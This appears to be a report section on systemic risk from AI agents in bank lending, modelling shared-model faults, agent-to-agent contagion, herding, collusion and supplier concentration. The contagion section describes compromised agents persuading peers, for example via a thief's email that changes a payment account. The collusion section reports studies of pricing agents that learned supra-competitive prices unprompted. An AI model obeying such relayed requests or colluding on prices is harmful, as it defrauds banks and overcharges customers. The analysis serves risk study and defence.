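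One explanation, from Nagaraj and Lee, is that agents may defer to their peers more under stress. Suppose every agent runs on a different foundation model and there is no faulty update. In normal months $\lambda$ is 0.1, so the average loss is $1,000 / 0.9 ≈ $1,110. In the 0.5% of months when markets are in trouble, $\lambda$ rises to 0.6, which raises the average loss to $2,500. The average loss over the worst 1% of months is then about $1,810, compared with an expected loss of about $1,120. Diversifying the models would not narrow this gap, because each agent already runs on a different one.

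The effect is much smaller than the $51,000 from the shared model, at least with these numbers. It also depends on $\lambda$ rising under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture because no experiment has tested it. They suggest measuring $\lambda$ when agents have less time, worse information or a higher penalty for being wrong alone.

If the conjecture is right, a bank could limit how much weight its agents give to other agents' decisions when markets are disturbed. Separating the agents into groups that do not respond to each other reduces tail losses more slowly. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, 16 groups removed about four-fifths of the extra tail loss, and 64 groups removed about nine-tenths. These reductions depend on the groups coming under stress at different times, but a market panic would reach all of them together.

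### Failures that spread from agent to agent

A failure can also start in one agent and spread. Suppose a compromised agent shares tools or passwords with four others, and the problem has a 20% chance of spreading to each. On average, the agent infects 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 others. If each newly infected agent spreads the problem at the same rate, the outbreak reaches about 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents on average, including the first, before dying out.

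But the compromised agent can also write to other agents and ask them to do something harmful. If it can message five agents and each complies with a probability of 10%, that adds 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The total is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which is above 1, so each affected agent now affects more than one other. The share $S$ of agents that a large outbreak reaches is the positive solution of

$$S=1-e^{-1.3S},$$

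or about 42%. Not every compromise becomes a large outbreak. Under the same assumptions, one compromised agent has a 42% chance of starting one, and otherwise the problem stays small.

A bank could easily miss this, because different departments manage the two routes. The technology department may measure 0.8, which is below 1, and declare the system safe while nobody measures how readily agents believe each other's messages.

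The result depends heavily on the assumption that an agent persuaded to do something harmful can then spread the problem by both routes. If it could only persuade others, the outbreak would grow only if the larger of the two numbers exceeded 1. Here the larger number is 0.8, so the outbreak would die out. Nagaraj and Lee think agents that share a workspace can usually spread the problem by both routes, because a persuaded agent often writes something there that others read and use. In the loan workflow, for example, if the intake agent believes a thief's email, it changes the account number in the loan file, and the payment agent acts on the change.

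Banks already divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. If agents could compromise each other only through technical links, splitting them into four equal groups would confine an outbreak that started in one place to a quarter of the agents. The split would not reduce the reach of an attacker who could start an outbreak in every group. If each compromised agent compromised more than one other on average through persuasion alone, dividing the network would not limit the spread.

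Persuasion needs its own controls. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that agents should be able to distinguish their own bank's instructions from text that another agent passed on, that a request should not carry a person's authority just because it mentions them, and that each agent should be able to message only those it needs to. The rule that the payment agent accepts approvals only from the review agent or a named loan officer partly implements these suggestions.

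All three results assume, for simplicity, that the links between agents are random, that each transmission is independent of the others, and that response to peers is strictly proportional. The model also treats message links as unrelated to technical links, although agents that share tools usually message each other too. Nagaraj and Lee do not know whether that overlap makes outbreaks larger or smaller.

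No one has estimated the numbers from real agents. The probability of a shock to all agents matters most and is the hardest to estimate, because a supervisor may have seen one such event or none. Even good data on total losses would not show which mechanism caused the losses, because a shared fault, a spreading failure and mutual imitation all make losses rise together. Telling them apart would require an experiment, such as changing which agents can message each other.

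### Whether AI agents herd

Economists say people are herding when they ignore their own information and follow others. In the standard experiment, each trader gets a private signal about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. Hansen and Lee (2025), as summarised by Nagaraj and Lee, repeated one such experiment with language models in place of financial professionals. The models followed their private signal 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which traders abandon their own signals, appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

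In terms of the formula, the models' ordinary $\lambda$ looks low. It rose when Hansen and Lee told the models to maximise profit, which is close to what a bank would tell a trading agent. The models then began to join cascades that paid, though they still passed up most of them, and they also joined more cascades that lost money. An agent's tendency to herd therefore depends partly on its prompt, which the bank writes. (Lee appears to have worked on both papers, so the experiment and the theory are not fully independent.)

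In another version, Hansen and Lee swapped the colours that marked good and bad news but still stated the probabilities in full. About a quarter of all decisions then became plain errors, such as buying on bad news. Nagaraj and Lee take this as a sign that the way a message looks can sway an agent, which matters for how failures spread by persuasion.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also found that language models mostly traded close to an asset's fundamental value in a market game that tends to produce bubbles and crashes among human players. The models' final results were also more alike than those of human traders, which suggests less variety in strategy.

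That similarity makes the herding experiment less reassuring. An agent that trusts its own signal protects the market only if other agents have different signals. If ten banks' agents run on the same model and read the same report about rising bakery closures, all ten may become stricter on the same day without copying one another. Some sound bakeries would then fail for lack of credit, and the next report would show more closures. Ren and colleagues' survey found evidence for and against herding, but no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

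Markets had this problem before AI. In August 2007, one or more large funds that traded shares by formula had to sell quickly, and the falling prices hurt many other funds with similar holdings, even though the funds had separate managers and no formal connection. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) recounts this episode from work by Khandani and Lo. It also reports a simulation of two trading agents that crowd into similar positions, in which the risk of a joint drawdown rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. The simulation's data are entirely synthetic, so the 2007 episode is much better evidence that crowding matters.

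### Whether they collude

Agents could also settle on prices that benefit their owners and hurt customers. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied simulated traders that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). According to Aldridge and Krawciw's summary, these traders kept their profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent.

They did so in two ways. Some learned to respond to price changes in a way that made it costly for a rival to compete harder. Others had a learning bias that made them discard some strategies too readily, so they never found the more competitive ones. It is debatable whether the second counts as collusion, since no agent punishes another for competing. Customers bear the cost either way, but the remedies differ. Better training might correct a learning bias, but it would probably make the first kind of agent better at keeping profits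 high.

Later work by Dou and colleagues found that, depending on the market, simulated traders could learn to ride bubbles together, which made prices less stable, or fail to coordinate, which made prices more stable. Language models can also reach high prices without being told to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), they set prices for competing firms in a simulated market and soon charged more than the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of their prompts affected how far above that price they went.

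These markets are simpler than small-business lending. A few sellers meet repeatedly and can see each other's prices, whereas a bank rarely learns what rate a rival offered a particular borrower. A bank's agents may also not learn from one loan to the next. The risk is probably greater where prices are visible, such as in deposits and trading.

Neither of the usual checks would catch it. A validator who examined one bank's pricing agent would find that it set profitable rates and broke no rule. Aldridge and Krawciw note that a review of intent would also fail, because no one intended the outcome. If two banks' agents each charged the bakery one percentage point too much on $80,000, the owner would pay about $800 extra in the first year, and both banks would record a good result.

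### How concentrated the suppliers are

The damage from a common shock depends on how many agents share a supplier, and the public figures on this are poor. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of UK firms, the three outside model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions. That figure is two years old and doesn't measure how many decisions depend on each supplier.

Such surveys can also miss indirect dependence. The five loan agents come from vendors A, B and D and the bank itself, with shares of one, two, one and one fifths. Economists summarise such shares by squaring them, adding the squares and dividing one by the total. This gives an effective number of suppliers of

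$$\frac{1}{0.2^2+0.4^2+0.2^2+0.2^2}\approx3.6.$$

Three of the five agents run on vendor C's foundation model. Even if the other two run on two different models, the effective number of models is only 1/(0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 2.3, so the bank has less variety than its list of contracts suggests.

In the ProSight survey, 88% of respondents outsourced some of the work on their models, and 96% had not ended any vendor relationship in three years over failings in model risk management. Only 2% thought vendors explained the hidden parts of their models very well or extremely well. These answers mostly concern ordinary models, since only 11% of the institutions used agentic AI. Banks seem unlikely to have more bargaining power over the developers of foundation models.

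### What one bank cannot see or fix

The bakery's bank can lower the limits on its own workflows if too many of them use vendor C. But it doesn't know which other banks use the same model, so it can't tell whether a sudden fall in their approvals reflects a real problem with bakeries or a model update that they all received. Aldridge and Krawciw describe the same gap in knowledge at a hedge fund, whose true risk may depend on decisions at rival firms that its risk process cannot detect.

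The bank also has too little reason to pay for a remedy. Suppose it could move half its agents to another supplier for $1 million, which would reduce its own expected losses by $400,000 and other banks' by $2 million. The move would benefit the banking system as a whole but lose money for the bank's shareholders. Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this for agents that can infect each other: each firm spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the harm its failure would do to others.

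Shared models also attract attackers. If finding a way to deceive vendor C's model costs $1 million and brings in $100,000 from each bank, an attacker profits only if more than ten banks use the model. Each bank that adopts it makes the attack more profitable, which increases the risk to the other banks, but it doesn't have to compensate them.

### What supervisors have begun

Supervisors can look across banks, but most of their recent questions are about individual ones. Anand and colleagues reported in October 2026 that three US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. One senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets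 within six months. Better recovery plans would limit the harm from a common shock, but they don't show how many banks it would hit.

A system-wide stress test comes closer to measuring this shared risk. In 2023 and 2024 the Bank of England gave about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms the same hypothetical market shock and examined how their reactions would affect one another. The exercise did not test AI agents, but a supervisor could use a similar design to do so. It could send ten banks the same 1,000 invented loan files and compare the decisions. Suppose two banks' agents are each wrong on 2% of files. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on fewer than one file on average. If they were both wrong on the same ten files, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.49, which neither bank could measure alone.

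Banks would find faults sooner if they shared incident reports. Suppose an update makes vendor C's model misread one loan file in 1,000. A bank with 400 loans a month would see its first misread file after two and a half months on average, and might dismiss it as a one-off. Ten such banks that pooled their reports would see about one a week. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, published a common format for reporting operational incidents. A report would help most here if it named the foundation model and its version.

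Some supervisors can also deal with suppliers directly. Since January 2025, UK regulators have had rules for critical third parties, which are suppliers that the Treasury designates because their failure could threaten the financial system. The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. Both were designed mainly for service failures, such as a cloud provider going down, so they have the same weakness as the proposed US vendor guidance when a model keeps running but makes bad decisions. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, covered agents in a 2025 report on AI. Aldridge and Krawciw find that the report identifies the gaps in governance but does not set out controls a firm could build.

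Releasing updates in stages may be the most valuable thing a supervisor could ask of vendor C. If a faulty update reached only 10% of agents before someone noticed the fault, the average loss per agent in the worst 1% of months would fall from $51,000 to 0.5 × $10,000 + $1,000 = $6,000. Nagaraj and Lee recommend staged releases for the same reason. The method works for faults that appear quickly, but it would not help with a weakness that every version shares or with bad loans that take years to default.

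### Whether more suppliers would lower the risk

The usual way to reduce shared dependence is to use several suppliers. The table extends the earlier example, in which a supplier has a 0.5% chance of a faulty update each month. It assumes that the suppliers serve equal shares of the agents and that their faults are independent.

| Suppliers | Chance that at least one fails in a month | Average loss per agent if one fails | Average loss per agent in the worst 1% of months |
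|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | $101,000 | $51,000 |
| 2 | 1.0% | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| 4 | 2.0% | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| 10 | 4.9% | $11,000 | $12,000 |

Moving from one supplier to two doesn't change the last column, because a failure does half the damage but happens twice as often, and both effects fall within the worst 1% of months. A second supplier is still worth having if the banking system could survive a loss of $51,000 per agent but not one of $101,000. Four suppliers halve the tail loss, and ten reduce it by about three-quarters.

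The independence assumption is weak because different foundation models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of each supplier's 0.5% comes from causes that affect every supplier, such as a widely used software tool or an attack that works on all models. With four suppliers, the average loss in the worst 1% of months is then about $45,000 instead of $26,000, so most of the benefit disappears. Attacks by persuasion may transfer between models especially well. Nagaraj and Lee expect a technical exploit written for one system to fail on many others, but see no reason why a convincing false request should fail.

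The total risk also depends on how banks divide the suppliers among themselves. Suppose there are two suppliers and ten banks. If every bank uses both equally, the failure of one supplier disables half the agents in every bank. If five banks use only one supplier and five use only the other, a failure disables all the agents in five banks and none in the rest. The first arrangement is better if a bank can cope with losing half its agents, because every bank survives. Otherwise the second is better, because five banks can still lend. A bank that diversifies for its own safety may therefore make all banks more alike.

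More suppliers also mean more work, because each new model needs its own validation and joint tests. A small bank that adds a second supplier might use up its testing budget and still test both suppliers' models badly.

The case for several suppliers is strongest for the banking system as a whole and for the decisions that would do the most harm if every bank got them wrong together. It is weaker for a single bank. The bakery's bank would probably gain more by limiting how much it lends each day through vendor C's model, taking updates later than other customers do, and keeping enough loan officers to work without the model for a few weeks. Not every bank can take updates late, because doing so depends on another bank taking them early.
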